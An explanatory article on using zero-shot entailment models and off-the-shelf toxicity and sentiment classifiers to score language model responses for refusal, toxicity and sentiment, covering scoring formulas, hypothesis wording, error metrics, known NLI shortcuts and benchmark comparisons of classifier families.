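# Zero-shot entailment, toxicity and sentiment classifiers as judges of language model outputs

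## What is being measured, and with which tools

Zero-shot entailment, toxicity and sentiment classifiers are programs that assign labels or scores to text, and researchers use them to measure how language models respond to prompts. Researchers typically send the same prompts to several models, then measure how often each model refuses, how often its responses are toxic, and how positive the rest are. Reading every response by hand soon becomes impractical. *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* (Leidinger and Rogers, 2024) collected 4,176 responses from each of seven models, or about 29,000 in total. Any automatic procedure that assigns a label or score to a response is a judge, and the reliability of a study's figures depends on its judges.

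### Refusal, toxicity and sentiment

A refusal is a response that declines to do what the user asked. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) uses a wider definition that also covers failing to carry out an instruction in full. It separates requests that a model cannot fulfil, for instance because it lacks information, from requests that it should not fulfil. Studies of safety behaviour usually concern the "should not" cases, but a judge that looks for declining language will detect both.

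A model may also apologise, say that it cannot help, and then help. For this reason Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, labelled each response only by how much of the requested output it delivered: all, a recognisable part, or none. They gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and found full compliance in 17% of cases and partial compliance in 4%. Definitions of refusal differ most on partial refusals, which decline or disclaim but still supply some of what the user asked for. A researcher has to decide how to count these before choosing a judge.

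Toxicity is rude, disrespectful, hateful or abusive language, and its exact limits depend on the labelling scheme behind a given classifier. Perspective API, a scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, defines a toxic comment partly as one likely to make people leave a discussion. *BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) counts language that is disrespectful, abusive, unpleasant or harmful as toxic. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) uses the word as an umbrella term for hate speech, violent speech and abusive language, and acknowledges that it offers no more precise definition. Toxicity is narrower than harm, so polite instructions for making a poison would normally get a low toxicity score.

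Sentiment is how positive or negative a text's wording is. It differs from regard, which is how favourably a text presents a particular social group.

Suppose a user asks for a speech that will humiliate a colleague at a leaving party, and the model responds, "I'm sorry, but I can't write that. I'd love to help you with a warm, funny toast instead!" A human reader would call this a non-toxic refusal with positive sentiment. If the model had responded, "Write it yourself, you pathetic bully", the response would still be a refusal, but toxic and negative. If it had written the speech, the response would be toxic and not a refusal.

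The properties vary separately, so one score cannot substitute for another. Toxicity may fall after a model update only because the model refuses more of the prompts that used to lead to toxic answers. Average sentiment over all responses, including refusals, partly measures how politely a model declines.

### Classifiers, encoders and entailment data

A text classifier takes a text and returns a score for each label on a list. The researcher turns each score into a yes or no with a threshold, often 0.5. Most classifiers in this field contain an encoder, a neural network that converts a text into numbers representing each word in its context. A small final layer converts those numbers into the label scores.

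Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained an encoder on unlabelled text so that its representation of each word draws on the words on both sides. Adding one output layer and training further on labelled examples, known as fine-tuning, turns BERT into a classifier. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, found that BERT had been trained too little and got better results from much the same design. Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BART*, joined an encoder to a decoder, which writes text from left to right, and trained the pair to restore corrupted passages. DeBERTa also modifies BERT, and its third version, *DeBERTaV3* (2021), learns by detecting which words a smaller network has replaced instead of guessing hidden words. These names refer to designs, whereas a checkpoint is one published, fixed set of trained weights. Two checkpoints of the same design can behave quite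 differently if they were fine-tuned on different data.

Entailment judges get their fine-tuning from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, the hypothesis. The best-known English training set is MultiNLI, with 433,000 pairs, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They took premises from ten kinds of American English, among them telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides and fiction. For each premise a paid annotator wrote one sentence that had to be true if the premise was true, one that had to be false, and one that might be either. The dataset includes these pairs:

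| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11 | The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11. | Entailment |
| I am a lacto-vegetarian. | I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy. | Neutral |
| Met my first girlfriend that way. | I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later. | Contradiction |

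One of the four people who checked the lacto-vegetarian pair chose entailment. Such disagreement was common. Each pair in the development and test portions has five labels, and all five agree on only 58.2% of pairs, though an individual label matches the majority 88.7% of the time. The labels record what people ordinarily infer from a sentence, which is a looser standard than logical proof.

To detect refusals with an NLI model, a researcher supplies the response as the premise and a sentence such as "The assistant declines to answer" as the hypothesis, then derives a score from the model's entailment probability. The same model can detect apologies or medical advice with a different hypothesis.

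### Zero-shot and off-the-shelf

*Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* (Yin, Hay and Roth, 2019) proposes a strict definition under which a classifier is zero-shot if its developers never gave it labelled data for the labels it has to assign. An NLI model that scores refusals meets this definition because it learned entailment from telephone calls and travel guides, without any responses labelled "refusal" or "not refusal".

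Toxicity and sentiment classifiers are trained to predict their labels, but on text other than language model outputs. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) used a version of Perspective API trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Dhamala and colleagues used a BERT model fine-tuned on a public set of toxic comments. Many sentiment classifiers were trained on product reviews, film reviews or social media posts. An off-the-shelf classifier is a published classifier that a researcher applies unchanged to text it was not trained for.

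The two kinds of judge go wrong for different reasons. With a zero-shot judge, the researcher writes the label, so a hypothesis that is badly worded or that the model misinterprets produces a wrong rate. With a toxicity or sentiment classifier, the original annotators decided what the label means, and the researcher cannot change it. The main danger is that chatbot answers differ from comments and reviews in ways that distort the score. This may have happened to Dhamala and colleagues, whose classifier marked fewer than 0.5% of texts as toxic. One explanation they offered was that it was trained on social media text, which differed from theirs. NLI checkpoints carry the same risk, since the premises in MultiNLI average 22 words and none of them is a chatbot's answer.

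Gehman and colleagues measured the effect directly. Three of them judged the toxicity of 100 web documents and 100 texts from the language model GPT-2, then compared their judgements with the Perspective scores. Agreement was 88% on the web documents and 80% on the GPT-2 texts, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.65. With only 100 texts in each group, chance could account for some of the gap in agreement, but lower agreement on machine-written text is what one would expect.

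*Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists other judges of refusal that fall outside this division: keyword search for phrases such as "I cannot", open-source classifiers trained specifically on refusals, and LLM judges (large language models prompted with written criteria). The training data for a refusal classifier includes both the label and the kind of text it will judge, though perhaps not the phrasing of the newest models.

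### Counting a judge's errors

To find out how good a judge is, researchers compare its labels with human ones on a sample of texts. Dhamala and colleagues did this for their toxicity classifier, with at least three crowd workers rating each text. They published percentages, and the following counts for 140 texts reproduce them:

| | Humans: toxic | Humans: not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: toxic | 39 | 9 |
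| Judge: not toxic | 19 | 73 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases that the judge flags. Humans found 58 toxic texts and the judge flagged 39 of them, so its sensitivity is 67%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the judge leaves unflagged. It left 73 of the 82 non-toxic texts unflagged, so its specificity is 89%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are true cases. Of the 48 texts it flagged, 39 were toxic, so its precision is 81%.

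F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so it is low if either is low. For the toxic class it is 74%. Dhamala and colleagues reported 79.6% because they calculated F1 for both classes and averaged the results, weighted by class size. Macro F1, a common alternative, weights the classes equally and comes to 78.7% on the same counts. If a paper doesn't specify which kind of F1 it reports, the figure may mostly reflect how well the judge recognises harmless text.

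Precision also depends on how common the property is. Suppose a judge has the sensitivity and specificity above, and 100 of 10,000 responses are toxic. It will flag 67 of the toxic responses and nearly 1,100 of the harmless ones, so only about 6% of its flags will be correct. The 81% precision measured on a sample in which two in five texts were toxic is therefore a poor guide to precision when only one in a hundred is toxic.

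Even the sensitivity and specificity in this example do not apply to the whole BOLD dataset. The judge flagged 48 of the 140 texts in the human check but fewer than one in 200 of all texts, so the sample must have contained a much larger share of high-scoring texts than the dataset. Oversampling flagged texts makes the judge's sensitivity look higher, and its specificity lower, than on the full dataset.

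Simple percentage agreement is misleading when one label dominates. Two raters who each call 1% of texts toxic at random will agree on about 98% of texts. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Kappa is often lower than raw agreement. When Li and colleagues checked an LLM judge of compliance against human labels, the judge agreed with the human labels on 95 of 100 responses, with a kappa of 0.86.

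### How these methods came into use

Using entailment for strictly zero-shot classification goes back to Yin and colleagues. Earlier studies had mostly sorted texts by topic, and many had trained on some of the labels. Their method turned any label into a hypothesis, such as "this text is about sports" or "this text expresses anger", and gave it to BERT models fine-tuned on entailment data.

The first results were modest. On ten topics from Yahoo, where always guessing the same topic gives 10% accuracy, a combination of three entailment models reached 45.7%, and a classifier trained on Wikipedia categories reached 52.1%. The entailment models did better on labels further from Wikipedia's subject headings, such as the needs of people in disasters, where their combined F1 was 38.0 against 27.7 for the Wikipedia classifier. The model trained on MultiNLI alone scored only 15.4 on that task, so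 the choice of entailment data mattered a lot.

The method spread through a single checkpoint, Facebook's *bart-large-mnli*, which is the large version of BART trained on MultiNLI. Users can run it with any labels they choose in a few lines of code. Aarab (2026), in *BTZSC*, describes it as the first widely used model of its type. Aarab compared 38 checkpoints on 22 English datasets and found that NLI models had stopped improving with larger encoders and that newer kinds of model had overtaken them.

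Toxicity scoring of generated text developed separately. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentence beginnings from the web as prompts, had language models continue each one 25 times, and scored the continuations with Perspective API. GPT-2 produced at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more for 48% of the non-toxic prompts. Automatic scoring made an experiment of that size possible, and others adopted the same tool. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) counts 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models.

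In January 2021, BOLD combined several measures. Dhamala and colleagues prompted three language models with 23,679 beginnings of Wikipedia sentences about professions, genders, races, religions and political ideologies. They scored the continuations for sentiment, toxicity, regard, emotion and male or female wording. For sentiment they used VADER, which combines a list of words rated from negative to positive with rules for context. They did not measure refusal, because their models only continued text and had not been trained to decline requests. Leidinger and Rogers added that measure when they tested chat models in 2024.

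Many of these tools are still in use. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) scores completions with VADER, a BERT regard classifier and Detoxify, a toxicity model fine-tuned on comments, and keeps BOLD's sentiment thresholds of 0.5 and −0.5. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), a test of mental health chatbots, applies a ready-made RoBERTa toxicity classifier to their answers but notes that toxicity in therapy is often implicit.

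## Turning a label into an entailment score

An entailment judge pairs each response, as the premise, with a hypothesis such as "The assistant declines to answer". A tokenizer joins the two texts into one sequence, separated by a special marker, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The encoder processes the whole sequence at once, so its representation of "declines" in the hypothesis can depend on "I can't write that" in the premise.

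The final layer then produces three numbers called logits, one each for entailment, neutral and contradiction. A logit can be positive or negative, and a higher one means stronger support for that answer. The softmax function turns a set of logits into shares that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, written exp, and divides each result by the sum of the results.

Every hypothesis needs its own pass through the model for every response. Five hypotheses and 29,000 responses therefore mean 145,000 passes.

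The order of the three logits differs between checkpoints. Facebook's code for *bart-large-mnli* uses contradiction, neutral, entailment. The Hugging Face model cards give entailment, neutral, contradiction for *DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli-fever-anli* and contradiction, entailment, neutral for *nli-deberta-v3-large*. If a researcher runs the BART code unchanged on the DeBERTa-v3-base checkpoint, it will read the contradiction logit as entailment and give the clearest refusals the lowest scores. This won't raise an error, so it is worth scoring a few obvious refusals by hand first.

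### Two ways to get a probability

Independent scoring handles one label at a time. It drops the neutral logit and applies softmax to the other two:

score = exp(E) / (exp(E) + exp(C))

Here E is the entailment logit and C the contradiction logit. The score is above 0.5 whenever E is larger than C.

Competitive scoring takes a list of labels, ignores everything except their entailment logits, and applies softmax across the list:

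score of label i = exp(Eᵢ) / (exp(E₁) + exp(E₂) + … + exp(Eₙ))

Hugging Face, a company that hosts checkpoints and publishes software for running them, offers both conversions in its zero-shot classification function. Competitive scoring is the default, and a setting called *multi_label* switches to independent scoring. If there is only one label, the function automatically uses independent scoring, because competitive scoring would always give that label a 1.

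Independent scoring is right when several labels can be true together, or when the study measures a single property. Hugging Face's documentation uses the example "I have a problem with my iphone that needs to be resolved asap!" A small DeBERTa checkpoint, scoring each label independently, gave "urgent" 0.996 and "phone" 0.992. When *bart-large-mnli* scored the same complaint with the labels in competition, "urgent" got 0.504 and "phone" got 0.479, so at a threshold of 0.5 the complaint would not count as being about a phone.

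Competitive scoring is right when exactly one label on the list must be true. One reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *New pipeline for zero-shot text classification* recommends it wherever possible. Picking the best of several labels is easier than judging each one from its name alone, and independent scoring sometimes gives many labels scores above 0.9.

Refusals often break the condition that only one label is true. Suppose a user describes a rash and asks for a diagnosis, and the model responds, "I can't diagnose you, but this sounds like eczema, and a mild steroid cream usually helps." The logits in this table are invented:

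| Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Independent score | Competitive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant declines to answer | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| The assistant answers the question | 3.0 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

For the refusal hypothesis, independent scoring gives exp(2.0) / (exp(2.0) + exp(−0.5)), or 0.92. Competitive scoring gives exp(2.0) / (exp(2.0) + exp(3.0)), or 0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, the response counts as a refusal only under independent scoring, even though the model's output is the same in both cases. This is because independent scoring measures whether the response contains a refusal, while competitive scoring measures whether it is more of a refusal than an answer. Independent scoring is usually the better starting point for measuring a refusal rate, with a separate hypothesis to find responses that also help.

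Competitive scoring also fails when no label fits. Suppose the response is "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the labels "The assistant declines to answer" and "The assistant apologises" have entailment logits of −2 and −3. The refusal label would score 0.73, even though both labels are wrong, because its logit is the higher of the two.

Independent scoring also has a weakness. Because it drops the neutral logit, it can give a high score to a response that has nothing to do with the hypothesis. Suppose the logits for such a response are −1 for entailment, 4 for neutral and −3 for contradiction (again invented). The independent score is 0.88, but a softmax over all three logits would put entailment at less than 1%.

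The DeBERTa-v3-base card uses this three-way softmax in its example code. Yin and colleagues also counted neutral against the label, by merging it with contradiction into a "non-entailment" class before training. Keeping neutral is stricter than dropping it, and may be too strict for loosely worded labels, since few texts about an election entail "This text is about politics". A researcher who saves all three logits can calculate every version later and see which agrees best with human labels.

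### The hypothesis, its rivals and the prompt

By default, Hugging Face's function inserts each label into the template "This example is {}.", so the label "refusal" produces the unnatural English "This example is refusal." It is better to write the whole hypothesis by setting the template to "{}" and using full sentences as labels. The sentences should go in as a list, because the function splits a plain string at its commas and would turn "The assistant apologises, then declines" into two labels.

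Small changes in wording can have large effects. One user in the Hugging Face thread scored a short text about bagels and cream cheese against several spellings of the same label, using a compact version of BART and independent scoring:

| Label | Score |
|---|---|
| food & drink | 0.60 |
| food and drink | 0.47 |
| Food & Drink | 0.18 |
| Food and Drink | 0.12 |
| Foods & Drinks | 0.01 |

Changing only the capitalization lowered the score from 0.60 to 0.18. This result comes from a single text, but it shows why a paper should print its hypotheses exactly as they were used.

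Under competitive scoring, the rival labels matter as much as the wording. Suppose "The assistant declines to answer" has an entailment logit of 2 and its only rival, "The assistant answers the question", has a logit of 1. The refusal label scores 0.73. If the researcher adds "The assistant refuses to help", also with a logit of 2, the two refusal labels split the probability and each scores 0.42, below 0.5, even though the response is the same. Near-synonyms therefore do not belong on the same list unless the researcher adds their scores together.

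The premise can be the response alone or the user's prompt followed by the response. Some responses can't be interpreted without the prompt. "No." is an answer if the user asked whether bleach and ammonia are safe to mix, but a refusal if the user asked for a poem. A model asked to draft a rejection letter may write "We are unable to offer you a place", which on its own looks like a refusal.

A premise that includes the prompt contains two speakers, and the judge may attribute the user's words to the assistant. If the user wrote "My doctor won't answer my questions", that sentence could support "The assistant declines to answer" whatever the model said. The prompt alone would also entail a hypothesis about medical topics. Labelling the speakers, as in "The user asks" and "The assistant responds", may help, but a model can't have learned that format from MultiNLI, which contains no chatbot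 exchanges. Using the response alone is simpler when responses are full sentences. If many are very short, a researcher should score a labelled sample with and without the prompt.

### Responses that are too long

Every checkpoint has a maximum input length. *MoritzLaurer/deberta-v3-base-zeroshot-v2.0*, a page by the software company Superlinked, gives a limit of 512 tokens for one DeBERTa checkpoint made for zero-shot classification. That is somewhat under 400 English words for the premise and hypothesis together. When the input is too long, Hugging Face's function shortens only the premise, which cuts off the end of the response. If the prompt comes first in the premise, a long prompt can push out the entire response.

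Truncation affects some properties more than others. Most outright refusals come in the first sentence, so a judge will usually still detect them. But a response that declines to give the important step after 500 words of background will look like ordinary help, and so will one that ends with a warning the study was meant to count.

The usual remedy is to split the response into passages, score each against the hypothesis, and combine the scores. A commenter in the forum thread suggested this for long documents but acknowledged that there was no ideal solution. Passages of a few sentences also resemble the short premises in MultiNLI more closely than a full page does. If the passages overlap by a sentence, a refusal is less likely to be split between two of them.

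How to combine the passage scores depends on the question. The highest score is suitable for checking whether the response declines anything, and the first passage's score for checking whether it opens with a refusal. An average is rarely useful for refusals, because one clear refusal followed by nine passages of explanation would average close to zero.

Taking the highest score makes false alarms more likely with each extra passage. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of passages, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag 4% of two-passage responses and 18% of ten-passage responses. A model that writes longer answers would then appear to refuse more often. Splitting also removes context, so "I can't do this any more" from a character in a short story may end up in a passage with no sign that it is fiction.

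### What experiments on wording have found

The most detailed evidence on hypothesis design comes from hate speech detection. In *Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection*, Goldzycher and Schneider (2022) used *bart-large-mnli* with independent scoring and a threshold of 0.5. They tested the model on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short artificial examples. These cover 29 situations, including both kinds of hate speech and harmless texts that a classifier could mistake for it.

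The hypotheses combined a few interchangeable parts, such as "this" or "that", "text" or "example", and "is hateful" or "contains hate speech". Accuracy ranged from 66.6% for "That is hateful." to 79.4% for "That contains hate speech." Changing "That is hateful." to "That text is hateful." raised accuracy to 77.2%. Hypotheses with "contains" averaged 78.2%, compared with 73.9% for those with "is".

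Because 68.8% of HateCheck's examples are hateful, a judge that called everything hateful would have been more accurate than the worst wordings. The best wording beat the 76.6% accuracy of an earlier version of Perspective API in the HateCheck paper. However, Goldzycher and Schneider chose that wording by its accuracy on the same examples, which favours it slightly.

The errors had a pattern. With the best hypothesis, the judge caught nearly all explicit hate, but it also flagged every text that condemned hate speech. It seemed to react to hateful words and anger wherever they appeared. Goldzycher and Schneider tried to correct this with four strategies, each of which combined the main hypothesis with others:

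- To check for a target, they tested hypotheses such as "This text is about women." and "This text is about Muslims." If the model found no protected group, they changed a verdict of hate speech to harmless.
- For texts that quote hate speech, they replaced the quotation with "[X]" and scored the quotation separately. They kept the hate speech verdict only if the quotation was hateful and the surrounding words entailed "This text supports [X]."
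- To recognise slurs that people use about themselves, they tested "This text is about myself." and changed the verdict to harmless if the model said yes.
- To catch comparisons of people to animals, they changed a harmless verdict to hate speech if the text mentioned a protected group, had negative sentiment and was about animals such as rats or apes.

All four together raised accuracy on HateCheck from 79.4% to 87.3%. Quotation handling contributed most on its own (4.6 points), followed by the target check (3.3 points), while the other two added less than a point each. The overall figure hides large gains and some losses:

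| Kind of text | Accuracy with one hypothesis | Accuracy with all four strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Condemns hate speech and quotes it | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Condemns hate speech without quoting it | 0.0% | 8.5% |
| Abuses an individual, not a protected group | 7.7% | 78.5% |
| Negates a hateful statement | 33.1% | 38.4% |
| Expresses hate with a slur | 85.4% | 72.9% |
| Insults a group by implication | 89.3% | 76.4% |

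The losses came mostly from the extra checks changing correct classifications to incorrect ones. For instance, if the model did not recognise a slur as a reference to a group, the target check labelled the text harmless.

Goldzycher and Schneider had designed the strategies around HateCheck's errors, so they repeated the test on ETHOS, a set of 997 real comments from YouTube and Reddit. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.6%, close to the 80.0% of a BERT classifier trained on ETHOS. Nearly all of the gain came from the target check. Quotation handling, the most effective strategy on HateCheck, made no difference. Combining hypotheses can help, but the best combination depends on the texts, so gains on artificial examples are not enough to justify an extra rule.

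The supporting hypotheses were also sensitive to wording. "This text supports [X]." gave the right answer for every quotation, "This text is for [X]." for 69.4% of them, and "That example is for [X]." for none. The perfect score is weak evidence, because every text in that test condemned its quotation, so a judge that always answered "does not support" would also have scored 100%.

The same approach suits refusals. A researcher could test "The assistant declines to do what the user asked" and "The assistant supplies some of what the user asked for" separately, and call the response a partial refusal if both score highly. Replacing quoted text with a placeholder would stop a drafted email that begins "I'm sorry, but I can't attend" from being counted as the model's refusal. Each rule would still need checking against human labels, as the losses on slurs show.

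Yuzbashyan, Banar and colleagues (2023) tested wording more widely in *An Exploration of Zero-Shot Natural Language Inference-Based Hate Speech Detection*. They ran 111 hypotheses through three models on four datasets, including Facebook comments, Reddit posts and tweets. On the Facebook comments, *flan-t5-large* had a macro F1 score of 66.8 with "This text contains xenophobic content" and 53.0 with "It contains xenophobic content".

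Their most useful finding is that a hypothesis that did well with one model on one dataset tended to do well with the same model on other datasets, but carried over less reliably to a different model on the same dataset. A researcher who changes the checkpoint should therefore test the hypothesis wording again, even if the responses are the same.

Some of the best hypotheses did not describe the texts. Yuzbashyan and colleagues took the comments about migrants and tried only hypotheses that named a particular kind of hatred. With *flan-t5-large*, "This text is misandric" (expresses hatred of men) scored 75.1, while "This text is hostile to migrants" scored 61.6. A hypothesis can evidently work for reasons unrelated to its meaning, so even a carefully written one still needs to be tested on labelled examples.

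That test should use different examples from the ones that produce the final accuracy figure. Yuzbashyan and colleagues reported the best of their 111 hypotheses for each model and dataset, which gave the three models scores between 70.4 and 78.5 on the Facebook comments and tweets. Someone who had to choose a hypothesis before seeing the labels should expect lower scores. *Detecting Hate Speech Targeting Protected Groups in Arabic Using Hypothesis Engineering* (Fat'hAlalim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to Arabic and reached up to 80% accuracy on a test set that was 70% hateful.

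### Why entailment models make these mistakes

An NLI model can do well on its own test data without learning what entailment means. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were relying on word overlap, predicting entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. That shortcut usually works on MultiNLI, where they found 2,158 training pairs that supported it and only 261 that contradicted it.

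The HANS test set has 30,000 pairs in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in half of them. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". In some pairs, the hypothesis is an unbroken piece of the premise, such as "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced".

On HANS, four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, were almost always right when the correct answer was entailment. When it was not, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would give 50%. BERT was wrong on every pair that swapped the subject and object. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data reduced the problem.

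Negation causes a related error. Of the 261 pairs that contradicted the overlap shortcut, 133 had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" and "I care". McCoy and colleagues pointed out that a model could get these right by learning another shortcut, predicting contradiction whenever only the premise contains a negation. Their BERT model was smaller than *bart-large-mnli*, so their exact figures may not apply to it. But the larger model also had trouble with negation, scoring 33.1% on negated hateful statements in Goldzycher and Schneider's tests.

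Refusals are full of negations and stock phrases, so these shortcuts could mislead a judge in both directions:

- "I can't recommend this enough" is enthusiastic praise. But it contains "can't recommend this" as an unbroken piece, so a model that relies on overlap could decide that it entails "The assistant can't recommend this".
- "I'm sorry to hear that. These steps can help" is sympathy followed by advice. It shares "sorry", "can" and "help" with the hypothesis "The assistant is sorry but can't help", and only the negation separates them.
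- "I can't answer that" is a plain refusal. But the premise contains a negation and "The assistant declines to answer" does not, so a model that has learned the negation shortcut could predict contradiction and miss it.

A hypothesis that describes declining without using the usual words of a refusal avoids some of the overlap. "The assistant does not answer the question" puts a negation in both the premise and the hypothesis, and may work better for the last example. A quick test is to score pairs of outputs that differ by a few words, such as "I can't recommend this" and "I can't recommend this enough". If both get a high refusal score, the judge is responding to the phrase rather than its meaning.

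Ma, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification*, tested for the same reliance on words in zero-shot classification by randomly shuffling the words of each input. A MultiNLI model's accuracy rose by 1.6 points on Yahoo topics and 2.7 points on news topics, and fell by only 6.4 points on film review sentiment. Ignoring word order does little harm in topic classification, because the words alone are often enough to identify a topic. It is more worrying for refusals, where "I can help, so don't worry" and "I can't help, so do worry" use nearly the same words.

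Ma and colleagues also found that the outcome depended heavily on the training run. They fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI five times with different settings and random starting points, and kept runs that were nearly equal at entailment:

| Test data | Lowest accuracy of five runs | Highest accuracy of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI entailment | 90.0% | 90.8% |
| Yahoo topics | 26.9% | 50.2% |
| News topics | 50.0% | 77.7% |
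| Film review sentiment | 66.1% | 70.9% |
| Voice assistant requests | 68.4% | 77.6% |

A downloaded checkpoint comes from one such run. Its entailment accuracy, often the only figure on the model card, may be a poor predictor of how well it will detect refusals. *A weakly supervised textual entailment approach to zero-shot text classification* (2023) similarly found no linear relation between entailment and classification performance, and further entailment training sometimes made classification worse. Scoring the same responses with a second checkpoint is an easy way to see how much a refusal rate depends on the run.

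Ma and colleagues questioned whether entailment training helps at all. They tested BERT without it, using only the ability to predict whether one passage follows another that BERT learned in its original training. That version scored 79.7% on film review sentiment, against 67.5% for their best MultiNLI model. It also did better at classifying topics and voice assistant requests. They then tried three methods for reducing reliance on word overlap. All three raised accuracy on HANS from 53.0% to between 64.5% and 67.3%, but they did not generally improve classification.

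Later results are more encouraging. *LIME* (2022) found that self-training, in which a classifier trains further on its own predictions, removes much of the instability. *Building Efficient Universal Classifiers with Natural Language Inference* (2023) added 28 ordinary classification datasets, rewritten as premise and hypothesis pairs, to five entailment datasets. The resulting models did 9.4% better on labels absent from their training data than models trained on entailment data alone. Neither result concerns refusals, nor does Aarab's comparison of checkpoints, which covered sentiment, topics, intents and emotions.

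## Choosing the model that does the scoring

Entailment is only one way to turn a response into a label. A researcher can choose among five kinds of model:

- NLI models give each label sentence an entailment score, and the highest score or a threshold decides the label.
- Embedding models convert a text into a single list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. They encode the response and the label sentences separately, and the label with the most similar vector wins.
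- Rerankers come from search engines, where they score how relevant a document is to a query. For classification, the response takes the place of the query and the label sentences take the place of the documents.
- Trained classifiers have a fixed output for each label and learn it from labelled examples. They include off-the-shelf toxicity and sentiment models, and any encoder that a researcher fine-tunes on their own labelled responses.
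- LLM judges read the response along with written instructions and write a label. Some software also gives the probability of each possible answer, which can serve as a score.

The models also differ in how much computation they need. A reranker, like an NLI model, needs a separate pass for every pair of response and label, so 29,000 responses and five labels take 145,000 passes. An embedding model encodes each response and each label once, so it needs only 29,005. An LLM judge can score all five labels in a single pass per response, but each pass is much slower.

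### The BTZSC benchmark

The broadest recent comparison is BTZSC, which Aarab presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. It covers every family above except trained classifiers, since no model may learn from the benchmark's labels. Of its 22 English datasets, 11 count as topic classification, six as sentiment, three as intent (such as what a bank customer wants) and two as emotion. Every label is a sentence, such as "The overall sentiment within the Amazon product review is positive", and all 38 models received the same sentences. These are the macro F1 scores of six of them:

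| Model | Family | Parameters | Topic | Sentiment | Intent | Emotion | All 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bart-large-mnli | NLI | 0.4 billion | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| deberta-v3-large-nli-triplet | NLI | 0.3 billion | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| gte-large-en-v1.5 | Embedding | 0.4 billion | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B | Reranker | 0.6 billion | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
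| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | Reranker | 8 billion | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 | LLM | 12 billion | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.67 |

The popular *bart-large-mnli* is no longer a good default. The best entailment model, a DeBERTa checkpoint, scored nine points higher with fewer parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Part of the gain came from the training data. Models that Aarab trained on five entailment datasets scored about six points higher on average than *bart-large-mnli* and a similar RoBERTa checkpoint.

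On average, NLI models were strong on sentiment and weak on topic, but *bart-large-mnli* did well on sentiment only when there was no neutral class. It scored between 0.83 and 0.96 on five sets of reviews, where every text is either positive or negative. On financial news, the only sentiment set with a neutral class, it scored 0.47, against 0.79 for the DeBERTa model. Chatbot answers are often neutral, so the financial news result may be the better guide.

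Among the NLI models, those that were better at entailment were also better at classification. But Ma and colleagues' training runs were nearly equal at entailment and far apart at classification. Entailment skill therefore helps predict which of two checkpoints will classify better when the gap between them is large, but not when it is only one point.

*Qwen3-Reranker-8B* had the highest average but is about 26 times the size of the DeBERTa model. The 0.6-billion-parameter version did about as well as the best NLI model. When Aarab plotted accuracy against speed, most of the models that did well on both were embedding models.

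The topic average includes four sets of Wikipedia comments with toxicity labels, which are more relevant to judging responses than news or politics. The last column below is a separate toxicity set from MTEB, another benchmark that Aarab used to check the results:

| Model | Insult | Obscenity | Threat | Any toxicity | ToxicConversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bart-large-mnli | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
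| deberta-v3-large-nli-triplet | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| gte-large-en-v1.5 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.49 |

The 0.08 for threats is far worse than guessing. The accuracy of *bart-large-mnli* on that set was also 8%, as you would expect if it called almost every comment a threat when very few were. Mistral-Nemo was the best of all 38 models on insults, obscenity and threats, but fell to 0.49 on ToxicConversations, where its precision and recall suggest that it put most comments in one class. A good score on one toxicity dataset therefore doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

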